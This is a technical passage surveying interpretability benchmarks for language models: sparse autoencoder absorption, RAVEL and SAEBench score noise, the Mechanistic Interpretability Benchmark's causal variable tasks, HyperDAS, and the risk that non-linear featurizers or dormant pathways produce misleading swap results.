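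Suppose the model represents Mumbai as the sum of an Asia direction and an India direction, $A + I$, and Paris as $E + F$, for Europe and France. Replacing Mumbai's continent with that of Paris should produce $E + I$.

| SAE | Latents active on Mumbai | Swap the Asia and Europe latents | Swap the India latent as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | Asia ($A$), India ($I$) | $E + I$ | $E$ |
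| Asia absorbed | India ($A + I$) | $A + I + E$ | $E$ |

With separate latents, the first swap gives the right vector. After absorption, the same swap gives Mumbai two continents, and adding the India latent to the mask leaves it without a country. No other mask works, because this SAE can write the India direction only together with Asia. The reverse task, giving Mumbai the country of Paris, also fails. It requires $A + F$, but the Asia latent is inactive on both cities, so removing India also removes Asia. A swap between Tokyo and Paris would still work, so the total loss depends on how many cities absorption affects.

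The Matryoshka design should discourage absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the hidden vector on their own, as must each larger group that contains them. For example, the smallest group might include the Asia latent but not the India latent. If the Asia latent does not activate on Mumbai, that group reconstructs Mumbai badly, and training penalizes the SAE.

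The evidence that absorption lowers RAVEL scores is indirect. Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption on spelling, by checking whether latents for a word's first letter fail to fire on some words, but did not measure it on continents and countries. In their suite, Matryoshka SAEs do best on both absorption and RAVEL, and a higher L0 improves both scores. Width fits this pattern less well. Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries for nearly every design, but the RAVEL scores of the ordinary SAEs in the study by Vafaii and colleagues stayed roughly level. Either absorption of city attributes doesn't grow with width as absorption of letters does, or other effects compensate for it. Karvonen and colleagues also hypothesize that feature splitting is why most designs get worse with width on some disentanglement scores, but the declines they describe are not in RAVEL.

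### Ranking SAEs without a neuron score

As a supervised reference for SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained DAS and a mask together, for ten passes over the data instead of two, and reached 0.87. They also treated principal components as latents and plotted the resulting score beside those of the SAEs. But they reported no RAVEL score for a mask over neurons, which they could have produced with the same code by treating each entry of the hidden vector as a latent.

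Without that score, the ranking can help someone who has already decided to use an SAE choose between designs, but it can't show whether using one is worthwhile. The SAEs would rank the same whether neurons scored 0.60 or 0.80, and in GPT-2 small the best SAE only matched the neurons. Mueller and colleagues later tested neurons, SAEs and DAS side by side on Gemma 2 2B.

Korznikov and colleagues tested a different kind of baseline, in which parts of the SAE stay at or near their random starting values. In one version, the decoder directions stay fixed during training. These SAEs scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for fully trained BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160 or more. In another version, each decoder direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at least 0.8. These "soft-frozen" SAEs matched the fully trained ones and reached 0.78 at an L0 of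 320. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that RAVEL can't distinguish learned representations from a large enough set of random directions.

That conclusion goes too far. The fully frozen SAEs scored at least 0.10 lower than the trained ones, so RAVEL does reward learned directions. The soft-frozen SAEs also have more freedom than their name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction of the form

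$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Suppose that 25 equally active latents share nearly the same learned part $u$. Their learned parts add up to a length of about $25 \times 0.6 = 15$. Their random parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about $0.8 \times \sqrt{25} = 4$. As a group, the latents can represent a learned direction well even though each one is mostly random.

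Because the mask can swap any number of latents, a high RAVEL score indicates that some set of latents, perhaps a large one, carries the attribute. It does not show that the SAE has a single latent for "country". Showing that people can interpret the latents individually requires other evidence.

### How large a difference has to be

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, evaluated the same SAEs five times with different random seeds. For the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, the Disentangle score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the Cause and Iso scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, so it can vary this much less only if they move in opposite directions, and these figures imply a correlation close to −1. Evidently, the mask in some runs changed more answers about both the target attribute and the other attributes, and in other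 runs it changed fewer of both. A Cause score from a single run therefore depends partly on how the mask happened to trade Cause against Iso in that run.

To compare two SAEs that each have one score, Chanin multiplies the standard deviation $s$ by about 3.93. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$, and 95% confidence requires a factor of 2.78 when $s$ is estimated from five runs. Chanin reports the resulting thresholds for Disentangle and Cause on the 65,000-latent SAE, and the same formula gives the other rows of this table.

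| Score | What varied | Standard deviation | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangle, Gemma Scope, 65,000 latents | Evaluation seed | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Disentangle, Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | Evaluation seed | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Cause, Gemma Scope, 65,000 latents | Evaluation seed | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Iso, Gemma Scope, 65,000 latents | Evaluation seed | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| Disentangle, BatchTopK, 524,000 latents | Training seed | 0.004 | 0.016 |

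The last row uses the spread that Vafaii and colleagues found when they trained the same design five times, so it is the relevant row for claims about designs. A difference of 0.005 may show that one particular SAE outscores another, but retraining the lower-scoring design could change its score by that much.

Chanin also tested the benchmark's metrics on artificial data in which the correct directions are known. This test excluded RAVEL because it needs a real language model that can answer questions about cities. Chanin's check of RAVEL, on Gemma, was weaker. Shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE lowered its RAVEL score from 0.697 to 0.290, close to the 0.291 of an SAE with random weights, so RAVEL can detect a ruined SAE. The sparse probing score, which depends only on the encoder, barely changed after the shuffle, from 0.858 to 0.857. It is still unknown whether a higher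 RAVEL score means that an SAE has found more of the model's real features.

To see whether the metrics improve with training, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated them at 28 checkpoints. The Disentangle score rose steadily for all four, while Cause and Iso stayed nearly flat. Chanin then divided the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 2.6 for Disentangle, about 1.0 for Cause and 0.7 for Iso, compared with 14.2 for reconstruction error. A single Disentangle score is therefore usually enough to distinguish SAEs as different as these, unlike a single Cause or Iso score.

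Similar SAEs are much harder to rank. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. The variant accounted for 25% of the variance in the Disentangle score, the training seed for 26% and the checkpoint for 49%. Chance would almost never produce a share as high as 25%, so the variants do differ, but the best variant was not the same for all three seeds. For the Cause score, the variant accounted for 2% of the variance, and a different variant scored best with each seed.

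The score also depends on the language model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of 0.483–0.492 for SAEs on the much smaller Pythia-160M. With randomly chosen training data, the score was 0.492 after both 5 million and 25 million tokens, although reconstruction improved. An intervention that changes nothing would score about 0.5 if the model always answered correctly, so scores in this range are weak evidence of which SAE is better.

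By these standards, BeFOND's lead of 0.079 over BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B is real, because it is about five times the threshold for retrained SAEs. The difference of less than 0.01 between Gemma Scope and BatchTopK at the same width is too small to be considered real. The ordinary SAEs in these studies score at least 0.11 below the supervised reference, far more than either source of noise can explain.

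## Causal variable localization in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025)

SAEBench compared more than 200 SAEs but did not score a mask over neurons. Mueller and colleagues made that comparison in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by testing neurons, principal components, SAE latents and DAS on the same swaps in the same models. One of MIB's two tracks is about circuits, the sets of components a model uses to carry out a task. The other, causal variable localization, is about finding the part of a hidden vector that holds an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition. This track generalizes the RAVEL test, because a city's country is one of many such results.

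### Matching swaps in a causal model and a language model

Researchers start with a hypothesis about how the language model solves a task and write it as a causal model, a small program with named variables that each depend only on the inputs and on earlier variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides the theory and treats such programs as simplifications of what a network does. A simplification is faithful if changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

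For two-digit addition, the program is the method that children learn at school. Let the two numbers have tens digits $a_1$ and $b_1$ and ones digits $a_0$ and $b_0$. The variable $X_{\text{Carry}}$ is 1 if $a_0+b_0$ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The output is

$$10\,(a_1+b_1+X_{\text{Carry}}) + \big((a_0+b_0) \bmod 10\big),$$

where "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source.

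1. Run the program on the source. The ones digits give 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Run the program on the base. The ones digits give 7 + 5 = 12, so the last digit is 2, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
3. Set the base's carry to the source's value and leave the last digit alone. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the answer changes to 32.
4. Make the matching swap in the language model. Choose a feature that supposedly holds the carry, run the model on 17 + 25 with that feature set to its value on 30 + 47, and check whether the model outputs 32.

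The number 32 is the correct sum of neither pair, so the model is unlikely to output it unless the swap has changed the carry and little else. Features that hold something different should lead to other answers:

| What the swapped feature holds | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 42 |
| The carry | 32 |
| The total of the ones column (12 in the base, 7 in the source) | 37 |
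| The whole sum | 77 |

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the program and the language model give the same output after matching swaps. As before, $\mathrm{II}(F,x,x')$ is the language model's output after the swap. Let $\mathcal H_{X\leftarrow x'}(x)$ be the program's output on the base $x$ when the variable $X$ has its value from the source $x'$. Then

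$$\mathrm{IIA}(X,F) = \Pr\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F,x,x') = \mathcal H_{X\leftarrow x'}(x)\,\big].$$

Anyone can submit a method. According to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a submission has three main parts: a trained featurizer, its inverse, and a list of the coordinates that carry the variable. Mueller and colleagues keep one test set private for most tasks so nobody can tune a method to it.

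Low accuracy can mean that the tester chose the wrong feature or that the language model doesn't work like the program. For example, a model that had memorized every two-digit sum would compute no carry, so no featurizer could find one to swap. If one method succeeds on a variable where several others fail, the others failed because of their own limitations, but the hypothesis may be wrong if every method fails.

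RAVEL also rests on a hypothesis of this kind, which the causal model makes explicit. The program for cities looks up the continent, country and language separately, then outputs the queried one, so swapping the country doesn't change the continent. In a program that derived the continent from the country, the same swap could change both. Researchers could score the same swaps against both programs to learn which is closer to the language model. MIB uses only the program with separate attributes, so it still has RAVEL's difficulty with attributes that entail one another.

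### Cities, multiple choice, addition and names

The RAVEL part of MIB covers cities only, with three target attributes: continent, country and language. Half of the prompts ask about the target, and the other half ask about another attribute. If the second half is split evenly between the two other attributes,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Cause} + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Iso},$$

which is the Disentangle score under another name. Changing nothing therefore still scores 50% or more.

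This assumes that the models answer correctly before any swap, which they often don't. Mueller and colleagues report RAVEL accuracies of 66.5% for Gemma 2 2B and 70.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, both below the 75% that Arad and colleagues describe as the benchmark's minimum for pairing a model with a task. The scored pairs probably include only questions that the model gets right. Otherwise an unaltered Gemma would score about 33% (half of 66.5%) with country as the target, but Muratore and Mathis got 50% on this task with random swaps.

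The other tasks have variables that are steps in a procedure instead of facts about an entity. Dataset sizes are from Arad and colleagues.

| Task | Variables | Training examples | Examples per test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (cities) | Continent, country, language | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice about colors | Position of the right option, its letter | 110 | 50 |
| ARC (school science questions) | Position of the right option, its letter | 2,251 (easy questions) | 1,188 (easy questions) |
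| Two-digit addition | Carry | 34,400 | 1,000 |
| Indirect object | Identity and position of the repeated name | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A typical multiple-choice prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its color and lists gray, black, white and brown as options A to D. The program first finds the position of the right option, which is fourth, and then looks up the letter there, "D". Telling these two variables apart requires a source prompt with different letters. If the source labels its options P, Q, R and S and its second option is right, swapping in its position should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the base prompt, while swapping in its letter should make the model answer "Q". If both prompts used A to D, either swap should produce "B", and a feature for the letter could be mistaken for a feature for the position.

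ARC has the same format and the same two variables, but its questions require some knowledge of science. The indirect object task is the one about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues used. Its variables are the repeated name and its position.

### Methods and autoencoders

Mueller and colleagues trained DAS as the supervised reference. They also trained binary masks (DBM) over neurons, principal components and SAE latents, so the same kind of mask selected both neurons and latents, as in the GPT-2 small experiment. The causal model gives the right answer for every training pair, including pairs whose answer should stay the same, so all these methods were trained for Iso as well as Cause. As a crude baseline, they replaced the whole hidden vector.

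The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs use JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training.

Unlike Karvonen and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues added the base's reconstruction error back after each swap. This prevents the decoding damage that spoiled some of the GPT-2 scores, but the swap does not transfer the source's error to the base.

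The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark repeats the procedure at different layers and reports both the average score over layers and the score at the best layer. The average includes layers where the variable is not yet present at the chosen token, or where the model has already copied it elsewhere. No method can do well at those layers, so the average understates how well a method can do at a suitable layer. The best-layer score tends to be too high because it is the highest of about two dozen noisy scores.

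### Scores on cities

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons (DBM) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
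| SAE latents (DBM) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Principal components (DBM) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Full replacement | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in every column, though later leaderboard entries have beaten it. Neurons rank second in every column, 4 to 9 points below DAS and 1 to 4 points above SAE latents.

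These averages look different when compared with the random swaps Muratore and Mathis made in the same two models. The random swaps scored about 61, 50 and 55 on Gemma and 62, 51 and 56 on Llama. The next table subtracts those scores from the trained methods' averages.

| Method | Gemma: continent / country / language | Llama: continent / country / language |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | +14 / +7 / +7 | +13 / +7 / +7 |
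| Neurons | +5 / +3 / −1 | +6 / +2 / +2 |
| SAE latents | +3 / −1 / −2 | +2 / −1 / −1 |
| Principal components | +2 / −3 / −5 | 0 / −3 / −3 |

The random swaps come from a separate study, so a difference of a point or two means little. But an average layer's SAE mask, trained on up to 100,000 pairs, separated the attributes about as well as a random subspace did. Neurons did only slightly better, so a method that matched them at an average layer would barely beat a random subspace.

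An empty mask, which swaps nothing, would score at least 50 on every attribute if the models answer all the unswapped questions correctly. With country as the target, some methods averaged less than this, as well as less than the random baseline. SAE latents averaged 49 on Gemma, and principal components averaged 47 and 48 on the two models. At some layers, then, training must have produced masks that did worse on test pairs than an empty mask would have. The masks may have fitted the training pairs and failed on new ones, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. Either way, part of the shortfall comes from how the masks were found and is weak evidence about what the latents contain.

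At the best layers, the masks clearly separated something. An empty mask scores the same at every layer, so the random swaps still give a rough floor. On Gemma, SAE latents reached 72, 56 and 59, which is 11, 6 and 4 points above that floor. Neurons reached 71, 65 and 58, which is 10, 15 and 3 points above it. The two differ mainly on country, where the neurons' 65 is close to the 67 that DAS reached. On Llama, they differ most on continent, where neurons reached 80, latents 72 and DAS 83.

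Gemma Scope SAEs scored about 70 at layer 12 in SAEBench, but their best-layer scores on Gemma average 62 in MIB. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the reconstruction error back lowered the score by about 2 points, so MIB's treatment of the error explains only a little of the difference. Most of it probably comes from the choice of entities and test pairs, because the supervised reference also scored lower in MIB, averaging 74 at the best layers compared with 87 in SAEBench. Scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not interchangeable, but SAEs score well below the supervised reference in both.

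### Scores on multiple choice and addition

SAE latents did worst relative to neurons on multiple choice. The first four columns below show results for the questions about colors, and the last two show results for addition.

| Method | Gemma: position | Gemma: letter | Llama: position | Llama: letter | Gemma: carry | Llama: carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
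| Neurons (DBM) | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| SAE latents (DBM) | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Principal components (DBM) | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Full replacement | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

For the position of the correct option on Gemma, DAS averaged 77, neurons 63 and SAE latents 51. The best SAE layer reached 65, compared with 77 for full replacement. A mask that selected every latent would match full replacement except for the reconstruction error, which would not be swapped. So either the error held part of the position information, or training failed to find a mask as good as swapping every latent.

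Too little training data may be the simpler explanation. There were only 110 training examples, and a mask has to learn one value for each coordinate. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 neurons per hidden vector, while even the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs have about 16,000 latents, so the SAE mask had at least seven times as many values to learn. But the number of values can't fully explain the result, since DAS learns many more and did best. The test sets also have only 50 questions, so each question is worth 2 points and a gap of several points could be chance. The 19-point gap between neurons and latents at their best layers on Gemma is less likely to be.

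The letter is easier to localize. Full replacement reached 100% at some layer in both models, presumably because the vector there holds the letter the model is about to output and nothing else that affects the answer. Methods do not need to separate anything at such a layer, so the average scores are more informative than the best scores. Neurons again averaged higher than SAE latents, by 11 points on Gemma and 6 on Llama.

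Every method did badly on addition in Gemma. Average scores ranged from 29 for full replacement to 33 for neurons. Even at the best layers, the masks reached only 43 or 44, and DAS and full replacement reached 35. Since no method isolated the carry reliably, these scores are weak evidence about whether latents or neurons are the better coordinates. Gemma may not compute a carry the way the program does, or it may store the carry outside the locations tested.

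On Llama, DAS averaged 54, neurons 47, and SAE latents 38, which is only 3 points above full replacement. Mueller and colleagues found that carry features failed when the source was a randomly chosen sum. This test is hard because a random source usually differs from the base in all its digits. Any feature that holds more than the carry will also copy some of those digits and make the answer wrong, as in the example where the ones column is copied and the model answers 37.

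### Latents against neurons

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are not better than neurons. The two tables of scores allow twelve comparisons: three city attributes, two multiple-choice variables and the carry in addition, each in two models. Averaged over layers, neurons score higher in all twelve, by 1 to 12 points. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same SAE collections, and the Gemma addition scores deserve little weight.

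At the best layers, SAE latents score one point higher than neurons in three of the twelve cases, all on Gemma: continent (72 to 71), language (59 to 58) and carry (44 to 43). Neurons score higher in the other nine, by as much as 19 points. The benchmark's project page mentions continent on Gemma as the one exception to the general finding, but that exception is weak. A score near 72% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the averages for the same attribute favor neurons, 66 to 64. The one-point lead on language is as much an exception as the one on continent.

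The same page describes SAEs as high-variance, sometimes close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst. The multiple-choice scores fit that description. At the best layer, SAEs score 99 for the letter on Llama and 65 for the position on Gemma.

In their discussion of RAVEL, Mueller and colleagues call SAEs the second-worst method, ahead of only full replacement, but their scores don't support this. Principal components average 1 to 3 points lower than SAE latents for all three attributes in both models. SAEs also don't consistently beat full replacement. For country on Gemma, both average 49, and full replacement scores higher at its best layer, 57 to 56. SAE latents do score slightly lower than principal components for the position variable on Gemma, 51 to 52, but that is a different task.

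Better-chosen SAEs or better-trained masks might beat neurons. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search hyperparameters exhaustively. Settings such as the learning rate may suit a mask over 2,304 neurons but not one over many thousands of latents, and some masks did worse than an empty one, which suggests that some training runs went badly. The choice of SAE also matters. In the SAEBench evaluations, Gemma Scope SAEs with 524,000 latents scored 6 points higher than those with 16,000, although the amount of training data also differed. A gain of that size would put latents ahead of neurons on all three city attributes in Gemma, but still behind DAS, which leads SAE latents by 8 to 11 points on cities in both models.

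Results on steering are similar. *AxBench* (2025) grades steered text on fluency, following the instruction and including a chosen concept, and even simple baselines outperformed SAEs on this benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled data to select and name the latents. They came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but prompting still worked better.

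## Stronger learned featurizers and whether their scores can be trusted (2025)

Among MIB's original methods, DAS had the highest average score on every city attribute. But the tester has to choose by hand the token where the swap takes place, and train DAS separately for each attribute. HyperDAS, by Sun and colleagues, removes both requirements by using a second network that reads an English description of the attribute and chooses the token itself. This makes the method more powerful, but it also makes it harder to know whether the method has found something already in the language model or created it.

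### How HyperDAS finds a feature

The second network is a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the parameters of another procedure, here a swap. For example, the base might be "Vienna is in", the source "I love Paris" and the target attribute country.

1. **Read the description.** The hypernetwork, a transformer with eight blocks, processes "The country of a city". As it does so, it also attends to the hidden vectors that the language model computes for both prompts, at every layer. The vector at the last token of the description then encodes what to look for.
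2. **Choose the tokens.** The hypernetwork scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving the base token alone. Here it should pair "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. **Construct the subspace.** HyperDAS learns one set of directions, the rows of a matrix $R'$, and adjusts it for each case. A small network turns the vector from step 1 into a new vector $v$, and HyperDAS reflects every direction in the plane perpendicular to $v$:

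$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2\,v v^\top}{v^\top v}\right).$$

4. **Swap.** As in DAS, the part of the "nna" vector inside the subspace takes its value from the "Paris" vector, and the model should answer "France".

A reflection keeps lengths and angles, so the new directions are still at right angles to one another. Only the part of a vector along $v$ moves, so at least 127 of the 128 dimensions that Sun and colleagues used stay in place, and the subspaces for any two attributes share at least 126. A country swap and a language swap can therefore differ only in at most two directions and in the choice of tokens. HyperDAS learns a rule for choosing those directions, and they can change with every pair of prompts because the hypernetwork takes both prompts as input, whereas DAS finds one fixed subspace for country.

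Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with MDAS, the multi-task version of DAS, on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the Cause score, then the Iso score, at each method's best layer between 10 and 15.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
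| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Average Disentangle score | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

Most of the 8.7-point gain comes from cities and verbs. Part of the gain may come from which tokens are swapped, since MDAS always swaps the last token of the name, while HyperDAS swaps more than one token in 53% of cases.

The symmetric version must locate the attribute the same way in both prompts. Sun and colleagues reason that a method that has located an attribute should read and write it in the same place. The ordinary version often doesn't do this. With three-token city names, it nearly always reads from the last token of the source name but tends to write into the second-to-last token of the base name. On cities, the Disentangle score was 83.9% with symmetry and 82.4% without it. On verbs, requiring symmetry lowered the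 score from 96% to 63%, below the 77% of MDAS. The result on cities therefore looks reliable, while the 96% on verbs depends on reading in one place and writing in another.

A single HyperDAS trained on all five entity types still averaged 80.7%. Its symmetric counterpart averaged 54.8%, with Cause scores between 2% and 22%, so its interventions rarely changed the answers. When trained on a city's country, HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for each pass over the data, but it uses less memory than MDAS when one network covers all 23 attributes. The hypernetwork produced very similar vectors $v$ for latitude and longitude, which is consistent with the difficulty all five supervised methods had with this pair on Llama 2.

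### Safeguards against a featurizer that does the work itself

A featurizer can get a high swap score by any method that produces the right answer. For example, a featurizer with its own table of cities and countries could recognize Tokyo from its hidden vector, look up "Japan" and write a vector that makes the language model output "Japan". Its high score would reflect that table rather than how the language model represents Tokyo's country.

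An even simpler shortcut could give HyperDAS high Cause and Iso scores without any separation of attributes. If its input revealed which attribute the base prompt asks about, it could swap the whole vector when that attribute is the target and change nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues therefore hide the part of the base prompt that reveals the attribute.

They also restrict the pairing of tokens. During training, the scores in step 2 are fractions, so a base token can receive a blend of many source vectors. At test time, each token may pair with at most one other, and a penalty during training prepares the hypernetwork for this. Sun and colleagues tried three strengths of the penalty on occupations, and all three versions had Disentangle scores of about 94% with blending allowed. With too strong a penalty, the hypernetwork mixed all the source vectors together and failed completely once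 it had to choose single tokens. Someone who tested only with blending would have wrongly concluded that it had found an excellent feature.

These precautions rule out particular shortcuts. But the hypernetwork still has access to the source run, so in principle it could infer the source's country and output a direction that pushes the model toward that country. Sun and colleagues accept that supervised methods like this can give false positives.

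### Higher scores than DAS in the BlackboxNLP shared task

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop opened MIB to outside teams as a competition. Only one team, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal variable track. They submitted two methods, both extensions of DAS. In the first, training passes the featurizer's coordinates $x$ through a small multilayer perceptron:

$$z = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat x = \tanh(W_d z).$$

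GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. This mixing happens only during training. The second method, the "orthogonal" variant, drops the perceptron and keeps only the tanh.

Arad and colleagues, who organized the competition, report these scores for city attributes on Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are averages over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

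| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal variant | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Perceptron variant | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |

DAS scores are therefore not an upper limit. The orthogonal variant scored 22, 19 and 16 points above Muratore and Mathis's random swaps on the same model, while DAS scored 13, 7 and 7 points above them. On other tasks, the new methods gained little over DAS. The perceptron variant averaged 81 for the position of the right option in multiple-choice questions, compared with 77 for DAS, and the orthogonal variant scored 53 on the carry in addition, compared with 54. The team submitted no results for cities on Gemma.

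Arad and colleagues attribute the gains to non-linear projections. But the tested swap doesn't use the perceptron, so its score isn't evidence that Llama stores a city's country non-linearly. The extra step more likely helped training find a better linear subspace than ordinary DAS did. The simpler variant did just as well, which suggests that the perceptron's extra capacity wasn't needed.

Even so, Arad and colleagues call for more controls, because an expressive featurizer might learn the variable on its own instead of isolating it in the model.

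### Non-linear maps that fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this worry is justified for unrestricted featurizers. Their theorem covers any invertible map from hidden vectors to new coordinates. It assumes that

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always lead to different hidden vectors;
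- at every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the variables of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task has some invertible map that makes the network pass every swap test. The map can work as a lookup table because no two prompts share a hidden vector, so it can give each prompt whatever coordinates the algorithm requires. A swap then produces a mixture of coordinates, and the map's inverse can send that mixture to any vector that leads to the right answer. Passing the test would therefore give no evidence about how the network works.

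The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it does. They used the indirect object task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and tried to locate the variable for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. On the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every training checkpoint, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy tracked the model's performance on the task.

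A smaller experiment shows that non-linear maps can also hide a real difference between layers. In a network that judges whether two pairs of inputs match, linear maps were less accurate at the third layer than at the first two, which suggests that the network no longer holds the intermediate results there in a linear form. Non-linear maps did about equally well at all three layers.

This flexibility has limits. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the new names. On one algorithm for the matching task, accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. The same map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but lacked the capacity to memorize 1.28 million. We would expect both failures from a lookup table, and they show why a test set has to contain new cases.

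Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem the theorem raises, but a linear method will miss anything the model stores non-linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though some had been found in small recurrent networks. Linearity is therefore a reasonable restriction for city attributes. DAS, HyperDAS and the perceptron variant as tested all use linear maps, although HyperDAS chooses its linear subspace with a non-linear network.

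### Swaps through a dormant pathway

A linear swap can mislead in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input to its output. For an input $x$, the hidden vector and the output are

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first neuron encodes the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The third carries the signal from the input to the output. In this example, the base input is $x=1$ and the source input is $x=5$.

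| What the swap copies | Hidden vector after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source and the base differ by 4 in the first neuron and by 0 in the second. A swap along (1, 1, 0) spreads that difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The second neuron, which is never active on real inputs, now contributes $2 \times 2 = 4$ to the output. The swap has the same effect as copying the third neuron, although it doesn't touch that neuron. DAS trains only on outputs, so its training doesn't favor either one.

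Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to learn a single direction for the order of the names, first among the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Swapping along the learned direction nevertheless removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while replacing all of the MLP's hidden units slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the effect of the swap fell to 13.5%. Most of the original effect had therefore depended on a difference between prompts that does not affect the model's output.

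The same procedure gave a much more credible result in the residual stream. The learned direction flipped the model's answer in 74.8% of cases, and still did so in 63.1% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the weights ignore. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. An MLP in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the directions among its hidden units have no effect. The residual stream has no such compression step, and information can't bypass it. RAVEL and its successors swap in the residual stream, so this form of the illusion is less likely to affect them.

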